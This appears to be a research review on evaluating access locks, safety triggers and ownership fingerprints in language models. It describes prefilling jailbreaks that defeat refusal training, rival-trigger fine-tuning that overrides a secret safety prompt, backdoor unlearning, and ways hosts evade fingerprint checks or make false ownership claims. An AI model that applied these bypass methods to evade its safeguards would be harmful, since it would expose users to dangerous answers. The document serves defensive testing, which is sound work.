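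The last column is less reassuring because the searchers opened 6 of the 20 copies made in the same way as the real model. The owner should therefore expect a similar search to open roughly 30 percent of such locks, with an interval from 12 to 54 percent. The real model may have withstood the search by chance, so the owner should repeat the search on that model from many different starting strings before relying on the result. The searchers opened nearly as many of the copies without a key, so most of the working strings are probably jailbreaks unrelated to the key, which a longer key would not prevent.

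An outside auditor, who doesn't know whether a model has a key at all, has to read the same figures differently. If p is the probability of a key before the search and s is the share of such keys that the search finds, then the probability of a key after an unsuccessful search is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

provided that a search of a model without a key never reports one. Starting from even odds, a failed search leaves a probability of 9 percent for a one-token key, 39 percent for a three-token key and 50 percent for a ten-token key. The 0 out of 20 that supports the owner's claim of secrecy makes the search worthless to the auditor.

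A report of a failed search should therefore include the results on the controls and the search budget: the method and its settings, the number of strings tried, the GPU-hours or requests used, the lengths and positions covered, and the number of fresh starts. It should also give the best string found, even if that string fell short of the threshold. A string that unlocks the model on 40 percent of the questions counts as a failure under the rule above, but an attacker with another 10 GPU-hours would start from it.

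## Bypassing, overriding and retraining away the protection

A jailbreak can unlock a locked model without the key, so the owner of an access lock or a safety trigger also has to test for attackers who ignore the trigger. These attackers can use prompts that stop the model from refusing, train it to obey a rival trigger, or wait for later training to erode the protection.

### Why wrong keys are a weak test

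Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM's robustness only with wrong keys. They put random keys before locked questions, using ten keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). All three of their models refused every time, and they concluded that bypassing the lock without legitimate credentials is "nearly impossible". But they tried no prompt designed to get an answer without a key, so the experiment supports only the claim that a random string rarely opens the lock. The perfect refusals are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other scores, which imply that Llama 2 7B answered about one in six questions about the locked authors without a key.

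*Identity Lock* (2025), which puts a fine-tuned model behind a secret "wake word", also relied on guessing, and the guesses worked. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" unlocked the model 99.81 to 100 percent of the time, and the random words "Echo" and "Spark" unlocked it 17 and 33 percent of the time. The paper argues that a provider would notice someone trying the whole vocabulary because the model would refuse so often. But an attacker who started with a lucky synonym would cause very few refusals.

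### Getting an answer without the key

Li and Kim attacked their own version of SudoLM with prefilling. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, in a tone of agreement, and the model continues from there. This tends to work because training a model to refuse often affects little more than the first few tokens of its replies.

| Locked knowledge | Answered when simply asked | Answered after prefilling |
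|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.27% | 45.73% |
| 20 invented authors | 66.94% | 85.56% |

The invented promise about medical knowledge allowed correct answers to 5 of 500 questions. At a rate of 45.73 percent, this attack would get answers to about 229 of them. A real attacker could also try several attacks on each question and keep whatever worked.

These rates count all answers, correct or not. With the right key, Li and Kim's model answered only 42.5 percent of the questions about locked authors correctly. If its answers under attack are no better, the attacker gets about 36 correct answers per 100 questions, mixed with 50 wrong ones.

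Much of the medical knowledge that a bypass exposes is already public. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to medical questions, the locked model with its key scored 84.1, and the untouched Llama 2 7B, which anyone can download, scored 75.4. A bypass therefore matters less if the owner only wants to protect the extra knowledge, unless that knowledge includes something like patients' records. It is still a serious problem for an owner who must not give medical advice to the public.

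A fair objection to the prefilling result is that prefilling requires an interface where the customer can begin the model's reply, and SudoLM's threat model doesn't include one. An owner whose service doesn't offer such an interface needs to test with attacks that work through the prompt alone.

*Locket* (2025), which proposes a rival method for locking features of a model, comes closer to that. It attacked password-locked models with GCG, with long prompts full of examples, and with a program that writes and refines jailbreaks. These attacks broke the password locks more often than they broke Locket's. Locket's developers had an interest in that outcome, but SudoLM's owners would still need to run the same attacks before claiming that a prompt can't open their lock.

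### Whether SafeTrigger should have to stop jailbreaks

Prefilling defeated SafeTrigger almost completely. After the hostile fine-tuning, the defended model answered 5.45 percent of harmful questions when asked directly and 94.55 percent after prefilling. A model with no defence answered 94.91 percent. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 4.72 out of 5, so the result is not an artefact of the keyword list used for scoring. On a second set of questions, prefilling raised the share of harmful answers from 1.35 to 97.12 percent.

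Li and Kim point out that SafeTrigger is meant to counter hostile fine-tuning, not jailbreaks, and the original threat model, which centres on uploaded training data, supports them. Since SafeTrigger only has to leave the customised model about as safe as the original, its result should be compared with that of the original Llama 2 chat model under the same prefilling attack, which Li and Kim don't report. If the attack also succeeds 95 percent of the time against the original, SafeTrigger has met its goal. If it succeeds less often, the hostile fine-tuning did damage that SafeTrigger failed to repair.

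Even so, Wang and colleagues overstate their result in the paper's abstract, where they write that safe responses "are ensured" once the provider adds the secret prompt. A provider who believed this would badly underestimate its risk, because a customer who goes to the trouble of uploading 100 harmful examples will probably try a jailbreak too. The experiments support only a narrower claim about direct questions after certain kinds of hostile training.

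### Overriding a safety trigger with another one

Li and Kim found that a customer can override SafeTrigger's secret prompt without guessing it. They added 11 examples to the customer's upload, each a harmful question with a harmful answer, preceded by a random string the customer chose. When both this string and the provider's secret prompt were present, the model answered 18.86 percent of harmful questions, up from 5.5 percent. When all 111 harmful examples carried the customer's string, it answered 26.79 percent.

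The first version of the attack also used 111 harmful examples instead of 100, and Li and Kim ran no control with the 11 extra examples but without the string. The extra examples probably explain little of the increase, but a tester who repeats the experiment should check.

They then kept the data for the 11-example attack fixed and changed only the training settings.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes over the data | Harmful questions answered |
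|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 36 | 8 | 12.83% |
| 0.00005 | 12 | 5 | 18.86% |
| 0.00003 | 24 | 5 | 19.62% |
| 0.00005 | 24 | 5 | 30.56% |
| 0.00005 | 12 | 6 | 33.21% |

One extra pass over the data raised the rate from 18.86 to 33.21 percent. The percentages fit a test of 265 questions, which gives intervals of roughly 9 to 17 percent for the lowest rate and 28 to 39 percent for the highest, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap between them. Random variation between training runs might explain some of it, since the paper gives only one figure per setting. Li and Kim measured the defence without the rival trigger only at the original setting, so SafeTrigger may also be weaker at some settings even without an attack.

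Testing only the first setting in the table would have shown that a rival trigger roughly doubles SafeTrigger's failure rate, while testing only the last would have shown a sixfold increase. Neither number describes the method in general. The attacker may also be able to choose the setting. Wang and colleagues set the number of passes themselves through OpenAI's fine-tuning service when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. If customers can choose the settings, the provider should report the worst failure rate found across all the settings on offer. If the provider fixes the settings, it should test those settings several times and test again whenever it changes them.

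Wang and colleagues did vary their tests. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on, the defended model answered 2.91 percent of harmful questions. When uploads trained Llama 2 to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", the defence cut harmful answers from 89.45 to 0.36 percent. But none of these attackers knew about the defence and trained against it, so the tests missed the weakness that 11 examples exposed.

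An owner can also cause this kind of conflict by accident. Li and colleagues put all four of their beneficial triggers into one model. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, almost all of them kept working. On Gemma 2 9B, the trigger for medical access failed much more often than it had alone, while the other three still worked reliably. When an access trigger fails this way, doctors with valid credentials don't get their answers, but no restricted information leaks. If a safety trigger failed in the same way, the model would answer harmful requests. *Locket* describes a related problem with password locks, where training the model to refuse one feature can damage others. An owner should therefore test the final combination of triggers, even if each one passed alone.

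### What ordinary training does to a lock

Model owners also retrain their models for innocent reasons, such as adding knowledge. Li and Kim fine-tuned their locked models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of general instructions, and repeated the tests. The medical lock's accuracy fell from 93.0 to 71.5 percent after Alpaca. This drop may not show how much protection was lost, because accuracy and precision both depend on the mix of questions, as they did in SudoLM's original scores.

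The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the ratio of permitted to locked questions in the test. For the medical lock, they fit a ratio of three to one. With 3,000 permitted and 1,000 locked questions, the model after training on Alpaca answers 90.35 percent of the permitted ones, or about 2,710. A precision of 76.13 percent then implies that it also answers about 850 locked questions and leaves about 150 unanswered. The resulting accuracy is (2,710 + 150) / 4,000, or 71.5 percent, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for the lock on invented authors gives a ratio of about 19 to one.

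| Lock | Further training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 93.0% | 99.89% | 90.76% | about 0.3% |
| Medicine | Alpaca | 71.52% | 76.13% | 90.35% | about 85% |
| Medicine | Dolly | 85.99% | 88.81% | 93.03% | about 35% |
| Invented authors | None | 67.4% | 96.81% | 67.92% | about 42% |
| Invented authors | Alpaca | 70.76% | 94.94% | 73.11% | about 74% |
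| Invented authors | Dolly | 78.85% | 94.96% | 82.09% | about 83% |

The medical lock went from almost no leaks to answering 85 percent of locked questions without a key, though nobody had attacked it. The author lock shows even more clearly that accuracy can mislead, because its accuracy rose after further training while its leaks increased. The model had become more willing to answer everything. The author lock's starting leak rate is uncertain, but both later rates exceed even the 66.94 percent that Li and Kim counted separately. A likely cause is that general instruction sets consist almost entirely of questions with helpful answers, so training on them rewards the model for answering.

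SafeTrigger seemed to last much better, but Li and Kim mention in an appendix that they added the same safety examples to the training data again. With those examples included, the share of harmful questions answered rose from 5.45 percent (15 of 275) to 8.0 percent (22) after Alpaca and 7.27 percent (20) after Dolly, increases that could be due to chance. The result shows that a provider can maintain SafeTrigger through an update, which is useful because the provider controls the training. It doesn't show that the trigger would survive an update without the added examples. It also doesn't justify ranking SafeTrigger above SudoLM for persistence, because Li and Kim did not give SudoLM the same maintenance.

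Li and colleagues tested whether their triggers would persist through further training without being replanted. Most still worked after training on Dolly. Training on programming code weakened some of them, and in some models it weakened the safety trigger more than the others. They describe the usual failure as a gradual weakening, without erratic behaviour. This is less reassuring for a safety trigger, because it stops a model from answering harmful requests only while it works.

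Li and colleagues' persistence test also measured only how often the behaviour appeared when the trigger was present. For an access lock, the dangerous change is in how the model answers when the trigger is absent, which is where SudoLM failed. The paper calls persistence tamper resistance, but its experiments imitate routine updates. Li and colleagues do warn that their triggers, which sit in the system prompt, persist best when later training leaves system prompts alone, and weaken when the new data contains competing system instructions. A customer who uploads a rival trigger to a fine-tuning service supplies that kind of data.

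A useful durability test would therefore involve training several copies of the protected model on different data, with different settings and random seeds. Half the copies would see the protective examples again during training and half would not, to show whether the protection lasts without being retrained. For every copy, the tester would count how often the hidden behaviour appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it. The tester would also judge replies by their content, because a test that accepted only one exact refusal would count "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry" as a change in behaviour.

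### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that it is sometimes possible to erase a backdoor without first finding its trigger, although this step is normally necessary. They studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in six models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, respond positively or negatively, or say "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

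They then removed one backdoor at a time. For 20 training steps, about 1 percent of the texts (roughly 200 in total) contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no such effect, so the model had not simply forgotten its backdoors through further training.

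To explain which removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of each component ℓ of the model on texts that contain a given trigger. They compared two removals i and j by adding up the differences:

CASD(i, j) = Σ | dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ) |

where d is the average change in a component. When the removal of one backdoor produced changes close to those needed to remove another, the other one tended to disappear too. The rank correlation between this distance and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. Those figures pool many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities tend to fall as training goes on, so they probably overstate how well the distance would predict the result of a new removal.

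The Gaperon models are the most relevant to protective triggers, because their developers put in the French and German backdoors during the original training. Much later, Bouger and colleagues planted a backdoor for lower-case text in the 8-billion-parameter version, and removing it also weakened the two older ones. An attacker with the weights might plant and remove a backdoor in the same way, and so damage the owner's trigger without learning what it was. Bouger and colleagues propose the method as a defence against unknown malicious backdoors, but it would affect protective ones in the same way.

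What the attacker gains depends on the protection. A model that stops responding to SafeTrigger's secret prompt goes back to answering harmful questions. A SudoLM model that stops responding to its key refuses everybody, because its refusals don't depend on the trigger. The result may also be narrow. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. The method would need to be tested on SafeTrigger's 150 random tokens before anyone could assume it works there.

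### Density and complexity as an explanation

Li and Kim trace the different weaknesses of their three methods to two properties. *Behaviour density* is how much of the model's possible output the trigger controls. A fingerprint controls a single phrase (sparse), while SudoLM and SafeTrigger control whole classes of answers (clustered). *Decision complexity* is how many judgements the model has to make. A fingerprint requires none, because the model only recalls a memorised answer. SafeTrigger requires one, whether the trigger is present, and SudoLM requires two, one about the question and one about the key.

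They expect sparse and simple links to be efficient, harmless and durable, but easy to trigger by accident. They expect clustered and complex links to interfere more with normal answers, wear off sooner and be easier to bypass. This explanation is plausible and fits their results, but they derived it from those same results, which cover only three methods, tested mostly on Llama 2 7B. They tried the fingerprints and SafeTrigger on a few other models, but not SudoLM. The only sparse method is also the only simple one, so the data can't separate the effects of sparsity and simplicity. The methods also differ in training procedure and amount of training data, and SafeTrigger's good score for persistence comes from a test that put its examples back into the training data.

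The explanation doesn't predict the biggest difference within their own data. Both of SudoLM's locks are clustered and require the same two decisions, yet when the model was simply asked for the protected information, the medical lock leaked almost nothing and the lock on 20 invented authors leaked heavily. If anything, density would predict the opposite, because facts about 20 authors are a narrower target than the whole of medicine. The difference probably comes from how hard the first decision is, since it is easier to tell a medical question from one about cooking than to tell 20 invented authors from 180 others.

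SafeTrigger's placement is also debatable. Its provider adds the secret prompt to harmless requests too, so the model still has to judge whether each request is harmful. By that count, the model makes two decisions, as in SudoLM.

Evidence from other groups is mixed on whether sparse behaviour lasts. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, the two backdoors with a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove by accident, and kept working nearly every time after other kinds were removed, which supports the idea. However, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did affect some of the others, so Bouger and colleagues suggest that it may rely on a broader mechanism in the model, whereas Li and Kim picture it as an isolated point. The explanation also leaves out differences between models. Li and colleagues found that the same access trigger coexisted well with three others in Llama 3.1 and Qwen but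 not in Gemma.

A proper test would vary density and complexity separately. A tester could plant four triggers, each in its own copy of the same model, with equal amounts of data and the same training procedure: a fixed sentence that always follows the trigger, a fixed sentence that follows it only on medical questions, a refusal that always follows it, and a refusal that follows it only on medical questions. The tester should repeat this with several random seeds and in at least two model families. If the explanation is right, the fixed sentences should last longer than the refusals under further training, and within each pair the version limited to medical questions should fail more often. Until somebody runs this test, an owner can use density and complexity to guess where a trigger will fail first, but not as a reason to skip testing.

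### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests can rule out a protection before the owner pays for the expensive ones. After checking for leaks without any attack, the owner could proceed like this:

1. Try jailbreaks through the same interface that attackers will have, including prefilling if the service permits it. Run them on the unprotected original as well. This requires no training, and if half the locked answers come out, a search for the key is a waste of money.
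2. Search for the key and for other strings that open the lock.
3. If customers can upload training data, add rival triggers to it, under every training setting they could choose.
4. Carry out the updates planned for the next year on copies of the model, with and without the protective examples. Each update produces a new model, so repeat the leak check and the jailbreaks on every copy.
5. If outsiders will have the weights, let the testers try to train the protection away with the full budget named in the claim.

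An owner who has decided to publish a model's weights should test retraining first, because an attacker who can retrain the model has little reason to try bypassing or overriding the protection.

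## Testing a claim of ownership

Developers plant fingerprints because other people will have the weights, so a fingerprint has to survive whatever those people do to the model. It also has to convince a judge who trusts neither side. Nasery and colleagues describe one such dispute from 2024, in which outsiders used black-box fingerprinting to show that Llama3-V came from another group's model without credit, and Llama3-V's makers withdrew it.

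### Ordinary changes to the model

Most people who download a model change it without thinking about the fingerprint. Li and Kim fine-tuned their fingerprinted Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and after each round the model still answered all eight secret queries with the expected word. They then pruned the model, removing the weights that seem to matter least, and trained the pruned versions on Alpaca.

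| Removed from attention layers | Removed from feed-forward layers | Queries that worked after pruning | Queries that worked after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 40% | 50% | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Li and Kim chose these levels to preserve the model's general ability, but they give no scores for the pruned models. An owner therefore can't tell from the last row whether a thief could erase the fingerprint this way and still have a model worth using.

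Instructional Fingerprinting did much worse on other models. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, tested it as a rival to their own method. On Llama 3 8B, 70 to 80 percent of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning on three instruction sets. On Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, none did. Pruning just 10 percent was enough to disable every fingerprint on all three models, and so was compressing the weights to four bits each.

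The two groups pruned in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. The pruning difference can't explain the fine-tuning results, because both groups used Alpaca and Dolly. Hong and colleagues stood to benefit from a poor score for a rival, but the simplest explanation is that how well a fingerprint persists depends heavily on the model and on how the owner plants it, so an owner can't rely on a 100 percent result from Llama 2.

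A host can also disable some fingerprints by writing a system prompt. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) planted ten Instructional Fingerprinting queries in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The queries worked with no system prompt and with "You are a helpful AI assistant." When the prompt also asked for courteous answers, the probability of the expected reply fell below 4 percent. With other prompts, such as one asking the model to talk like a pirate, it fell below 0.01 percent. The researchers avoid this in their own scheme by training the fingerprint under many different system prompts.

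### A host who tries to hide the fingerprint

Nasery and colleagues studied a host who knows how the fingerprinting method works and wants to escape recognition. They attacked ten schemes and report that, for eight of them, every fingerprint query failed to identify the model. Queries failed 94 percent of the time for EditMF and 65 percent of the time for a scheme based on statistical watermarks. The model usually kept at least 90 percent of its benchmark accuracy. They trace these failures to four weaknesses.

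Many owners check whether the model answers a fingerprint query with the exact answer it has memorised. The host can defeat this check by making the model avoid the most probable words at the start of a reply. Users still get useful replies, because an ordinary question has many acceptable answers.

Memorisation also makes the model assign unusually high probability to the words of the fingerprint response. The host can limit its interference to cases where the next word's probability is suspiciously high, which leaves most ordinary answers unchanged. The owner can't prevent this by training the fingerprint more weakly, because later fine-tuning erases weak fingerprints more easily.

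A third weakness affects queries generated by search programs such as GCG. These queries don't look like text a person would write, so a host can detect them with a small language model and refuse to answer.

The last weakness concerns schemes without a fixed answer. In the watermark scheme, the owner trains the model to favour certain pairs of words whenever it discusses a chosen subject, such as health. The model also came to favour these pairs when discussing other subjects. When Nasery and colleagues had the model continue from common English words, about 35 percent of the texts it produced carried the watermark. From such texts they learned enough of the pattern to suppress much of it, though the watermark scheme was still the hardest to defeat.

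A strict ownership check requires the reply to begin with the whole expected sentence. With Instructional Fingerprinting, changing the first token of the reply defeated this check every time. An owner can respond with a more lenient check that accepts the key word anywhere in the reply, but the same change still hid about 50 percent of the fingerprints on a small Llama model and almost 70 percent on a Qwen model.

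The trick worked that well partly because the training examples meant to stop the fingerprint from responding to wrong secrets had taught the model to reply, "I am sorry, this is a random message." The word "I" was therefore often the model's second choice, so when the host blocked the first choice, the model gave this neutral answer. A stronger attack hid every fingerprint even from the lenient check and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent.

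A host with another good model can do more to hide the fingerprints, although Nasery and colleagues' threat model excludes this case. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every reply, only two of their ten fingerprints remained detectable, exactly the number their rule requires. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a host who runs several models together and uses each to check the others' candidate answers. A secret reply that only one model rates as plausible is unlikely to reach the owner.

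### Fingerprints proposed in 2026

Several newer schemes address some of these weaknesses. Hong and colleagues spread the evidence over 192 ordinary questions, each with two possible answers. They edit the model so that about half of its answers change, then read all 192 as zeros and ones that encode the owner's name or another identifier. An error-correcting code divides them into 24 blocks of eight and recovers the identifier as long as

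2e + r ≤ 16

where e is the number of blocks that come out wrong and r is the number with a missing or unclear answer. On three models, the owner recovered the identifier after every change the group tried, including fine-tuning, pruning, compression, merging with another model and new system prompts.

The threat model does not include a host who deliberately alters answers, and the formula tolerates few wrong ones. Nine wrong answers prevent recovery if each falls in a different block. A host who gave the wrong answer to one two-choice question in twenty would spoil about eight blocks on average, the most that still allows recovery. But an owner with 183 correct answers out of 192 would still have overwhelming evidence from a simple count, since an unmarked copy of the same model should match only about half. It would therefore make sense to count the matches as well as decode them.

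Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, leave the model unchanged. They search for text that pushes it from its usual answer on a multiple-choice question to an unlikely one, and count how often a suspect model makes the same switch. The method separated derived models from independent ones with an average AUC of 0.9861 across four model families. The AUC was 1 on three of them, so it must have been about 0.94 on the fourth. They find the added text with GCG, which tends to produce unnatural strings. They assume in their threat model that the service will answer the queries, but a host that blocks unnatural text might refuse.

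*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a host who blocks abnormal queries, and its fingerprints mix languages in a way that should look more natural. But the owner still checks whether the reply begins with the expected text, and Nasery and colleagues defeated that check by changing one token. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most fingerprints survived compression and fine-tuning, but those are ordinary changes, not attacks on the fingerprint. An owner choosing among these schemes should first test each one against Nasery and colleagues' attacks.

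### How much a match proves

Suppose some of the secret queries do return the expected answers. The owner then has to show that an innocent model would rarely do as well. If an innocent model gives each expected answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gives at least m of k is

P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of k. Russinovich and colleagues use ten questions and accept a claim if two match. They assume that p is 0.1 percent, about twice the highest rate they measured in unmarked models. That gives a false match for 1 innocent model in about 22,000. The table shows how this changes with other rules and other values of p.

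| Matches required | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2 of 100 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 4 | almost certain |
| 20 of 100 | negligible | negligible | 1 in 9.5 million |

More keys help only if the owner also requires more matches. Two matches out of 100 are much weaker evidence than two out of ten, but 20 out of 100 are far stronger evidence than two out of ten, although both are 20%.

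An owner can lose most of this strength by asking the questions repeatedly. After Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned one fingerprinted model on medical dialogues, they needed 25 rounds of questions for a 99 percent chance of two different matches. Asking an innocent model every question 25 times, at the assumed rate of 0.1 percent per try, raises its chance of passing the "2 of 10" rule from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 42. The rates Russinovich and colleagues measured for questions made of random tokens were far below 0.1 percent, so this claim might still hold, but the judge has to do the calculation with the number of tries actually used. Testing many suspects also makes a false match more likely. Among 1,000 innocent services asked each question once, the chance that at least one passes the rule is about 4 percent.

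The calculation also shows how a lenient check can weaken the evidence. Nasery and colleagues planted 128 Chain & Hash fingerprints in a model and hid 95 percent of them from a lenient check, so about six still worked. If the probability p that an innocent model gives each expected answer is 0.1 percent, only about 1 innocent model in 200 million would produce six or more matches by chance, and the thief could still lose the case. But the expected answers in this scheme include common words such as "Sure" and "Absolutely", and a lenient check finds them anywhere in a reply. If that raised p to 2 percent, about 1 innocent model in 23 would produce six or more matches by chance.

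So the owner has to measure p on unrelated models, with the same check and settings as in the real test. If ten queries to each of 30 models produce no match, p could still be as high as about 1 percent, and the "2 of 10" rule then supports a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 230. Supporting a rate of 1 in 22,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a match, or 300 models at ten queries each. Both figures assume that a model's answers are independent, but a model that often begins with "Sure" may match several queries at once. The judge should therefore look at the highest score of any single unrelated model as well as the average.

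### Rival owners

A thief can also claim to be the owner. Li and Kim trained a second fingerprint, with its own queries and phrase, into a model that already had one, and both worked. A thief may not need to train anything, because new scrambled strings of the same kind also set off Li and Kim's original fingerprint. The thief could present such strings as their own secrets.

Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by looking at the earliest public version of the model. If a company publishes a model and someone else adds a fingerprint to a copy, the copy contains both fingerprints but the company's version contains only its own. The method fails if the thief publishes first, because the earliest public version could then carry the thief's fingerprint. This could happen with a leaked model such as miqu-1-70b, a company's internal model that an anonymous user released in 2024.

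A commitment like the one Adi and colleagues used solves this problem if it is dated. The owner commits to the model's weights, the secret queries and the expected answers before anyone else sees the model. A trusted service or public record establishes the date, so the thief can't produce an earlier commitment.

The date also stops a claimant from choosing the queries after seeing the suspect model. Chain & Hash was designed to prevent this by other means. A hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can steer, picks the answer to each question qᵢ from a list of 256:

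answer number = hash(qᵢ, all questions, all answers) mod 256

Claimants therefore can't pick the answers they want, but they can keep inventing lists of questions until one passes. At a false match rate of 1 in 22,000, somebody who tries 22,000 lists on an innocent model should expect about one success. The chance of a false claim passing is 1 in 22,000 only if the claimant fixed the list beforehand. Hong and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own scheme and require the owner to register a dated commitment before releasing the model.

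Even a dated commitment doesn't stop a false claimant who prepares in advance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. The false claimant trains a model and makes adversarial images that fool several independent models in the same way, then commits to the images and their wrong labels. When somebody else later releases a classifier for the same task, it is likely to make the same mistakes on those images, and the claimant presents the shared mistakes as proof of theft.

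Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked several schemes, including the early protective backdoor of Adi and colleagues, which used 100 abstract images. They tested a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image service, using a set of 100 adversarial images, and Rekognition gave 68.4 percent of them the label the claimant needed. A judge would have to set a pass mark between the scores of innocent and derived models. Their compromise mark was 42.4 percent and their strictest was 59 percent, so the false claim passed both. Making the images took about nine minutes on one GPU, not counting the training of the helper models.

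They did not test language models, but the same attack might work there. Wu and colleagues found that when they optimised their prompts too strongly, independent models also started to give the target answers, which is what a false claimant would want. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three more methods that, like Wu and colleagues' method, test a model without modifying it. Chain & Hash should resist this attack better, because any change to a question also changes the required answer. A claimant therefore can't adjust a question little by little until many models give a fixed answer.

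Liu, Zhang and colleagues discuss several remedies, all of which have weaknesses. A judge could choose the secret queries, but every owner would then have to involve the judge before every release, and the judge would hold every owner's secrets. The judge could instead run the claimant's queries on independent models and reject the claim if those models also appear stolen. But a determined claimant might copy these models by querying them, then craft evidence under which the judge's models don't appear stolen, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

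Innocent developers could also train their models to resist adversarial images. In one test, this cut the false claimant's score from 94.3 to 32.5 percent. The false claim would still have passed, because the compromise pass mark for Adi and colleagues' scheme on those images was 29 percent. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 86.3 to 83.1 percent.

### Secrets that work only once

A public proof of ownership reveals the fingerprint's queries and answers, so a thief can use them to retrain the model and try to remove the fingerprint, as with Adi and colleagues' images. When Li and Kim trained a fingerprinted model to answer leaked queries differently, its fingerprint success rate fell to 0 percent. The owner can plant new fingerprints in the next release, but not in copies already stolen.

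"Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" proposes a central registry, which would help establish which of several rival claims came first. Li and Kim object that the registry could leak the secrets it stores. It could store only cryptographic commitments to them, but then it couldn't check in advance whether the queries also work on unrelated models, so a false claimant could register as easily as an honest owner.

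Planting many keys lets the owner reveal a few at a time, if the revealed keys don't give away the rest. Instructional Fingerprinting doesn't meet this condition, because its ten queries share one answer. In Chain & Hash, the judge needs the whole list of questions to check any single answer, so each list can support only one proof. An owner who expects several disputes should plant a separate list for each.

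Some evidence suggests that unrevealed keys can survive when others leak. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares the attention patterns of two models, describes training a suspect model to hide its resemblance on leaked test inputs. The effect was mostly limited to those inputs, which supports keeping some inputs private. But the experiment covered only one pair of models with a small training budget, and the paper doesn't claim that the method would withstand an unrestricted attacker. The Trojan Detection Challenge provides contrary evidence, since knowing a trigger sped up the search for others.

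An owner may be able to prove a claim without publishing the secret fingerprints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, or a trusted third party who holds the fingerprints and decides disputes. Either could keep the fingerprints from the public, but the host would still have access to the queries because its server has to answer them, and a host who suspects a test can search its logs.

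Revealed keys also lose their value as evidence, even if nobody has removed them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a dishonest service can train a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. Once a query and its answer are public, a match may show only that somebody trained on them, so the owner has to stop using both. An owner who plants 100 questions in ten separate lists has enough for about ten disputes, or fewer if some lists are used to test suspects who turn out to be innocent.

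## What independent audits and contests can show

A company accused of copying a fingerprinted model has a strong reason to challenge the owner's evidence. When an owner claims that a model is locked, nobody has the job of challenging that claim unless the owner appoints someone.

The people who planted a trigger shouldn't be the only ones to test it. They know which string they used, so they tend to try inputs that look like it, and they test against attacks they have already thought of. For example, SudoLM's developers attacked their lock only with wrong keys, and the designers of the trapdoor defence missed the attack that broke it.

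Outside testers who know that a model hides a trigger tend to mistake other odd behaviour for it, and large models show plenty of odd behaviour. A test therefore has to measure how often testers miss a real trigger and how often they report one that nobody planted.

### Setting up a blind test

The largest blind tests so far come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, research teams wrote detectors for backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, and NIST ran the detectors on models that the teams never saw. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), NIST withheld the models because a team could have studied the models' answers by hand. The score would then have measured the researchers' ingenuity as well as their detector. NIST and its partners trained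 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with a trojan.

Even though the models were hidden, teams could learn about them from their scores. A team could submit a new version of its detector roughly every 12 hours and keep whatever change had raised its score. NIST therefore held back a further set of models to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test. In a single audit, it is simpler to limit the number of guesses.

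Before an owner invites outsiders to attack a protective trigger, both sides need a sealed answer that nobody can change later. The security company Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before its contest in July 2026. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes seven small models derived from the same public one: a demonstration with a published trigger, five decoys, and one model with a secret trigger sentence. According to the model card *Witness it*, the commitment covered the trigger, the response and the checksums of all seven models, so the company couldn't swap a model afterwards either. It also contained a random 256-bit number. Had the number been left out, an entrant could have hashed candidate answers until one matched the commitment, and so confirmed a guess without running the model.

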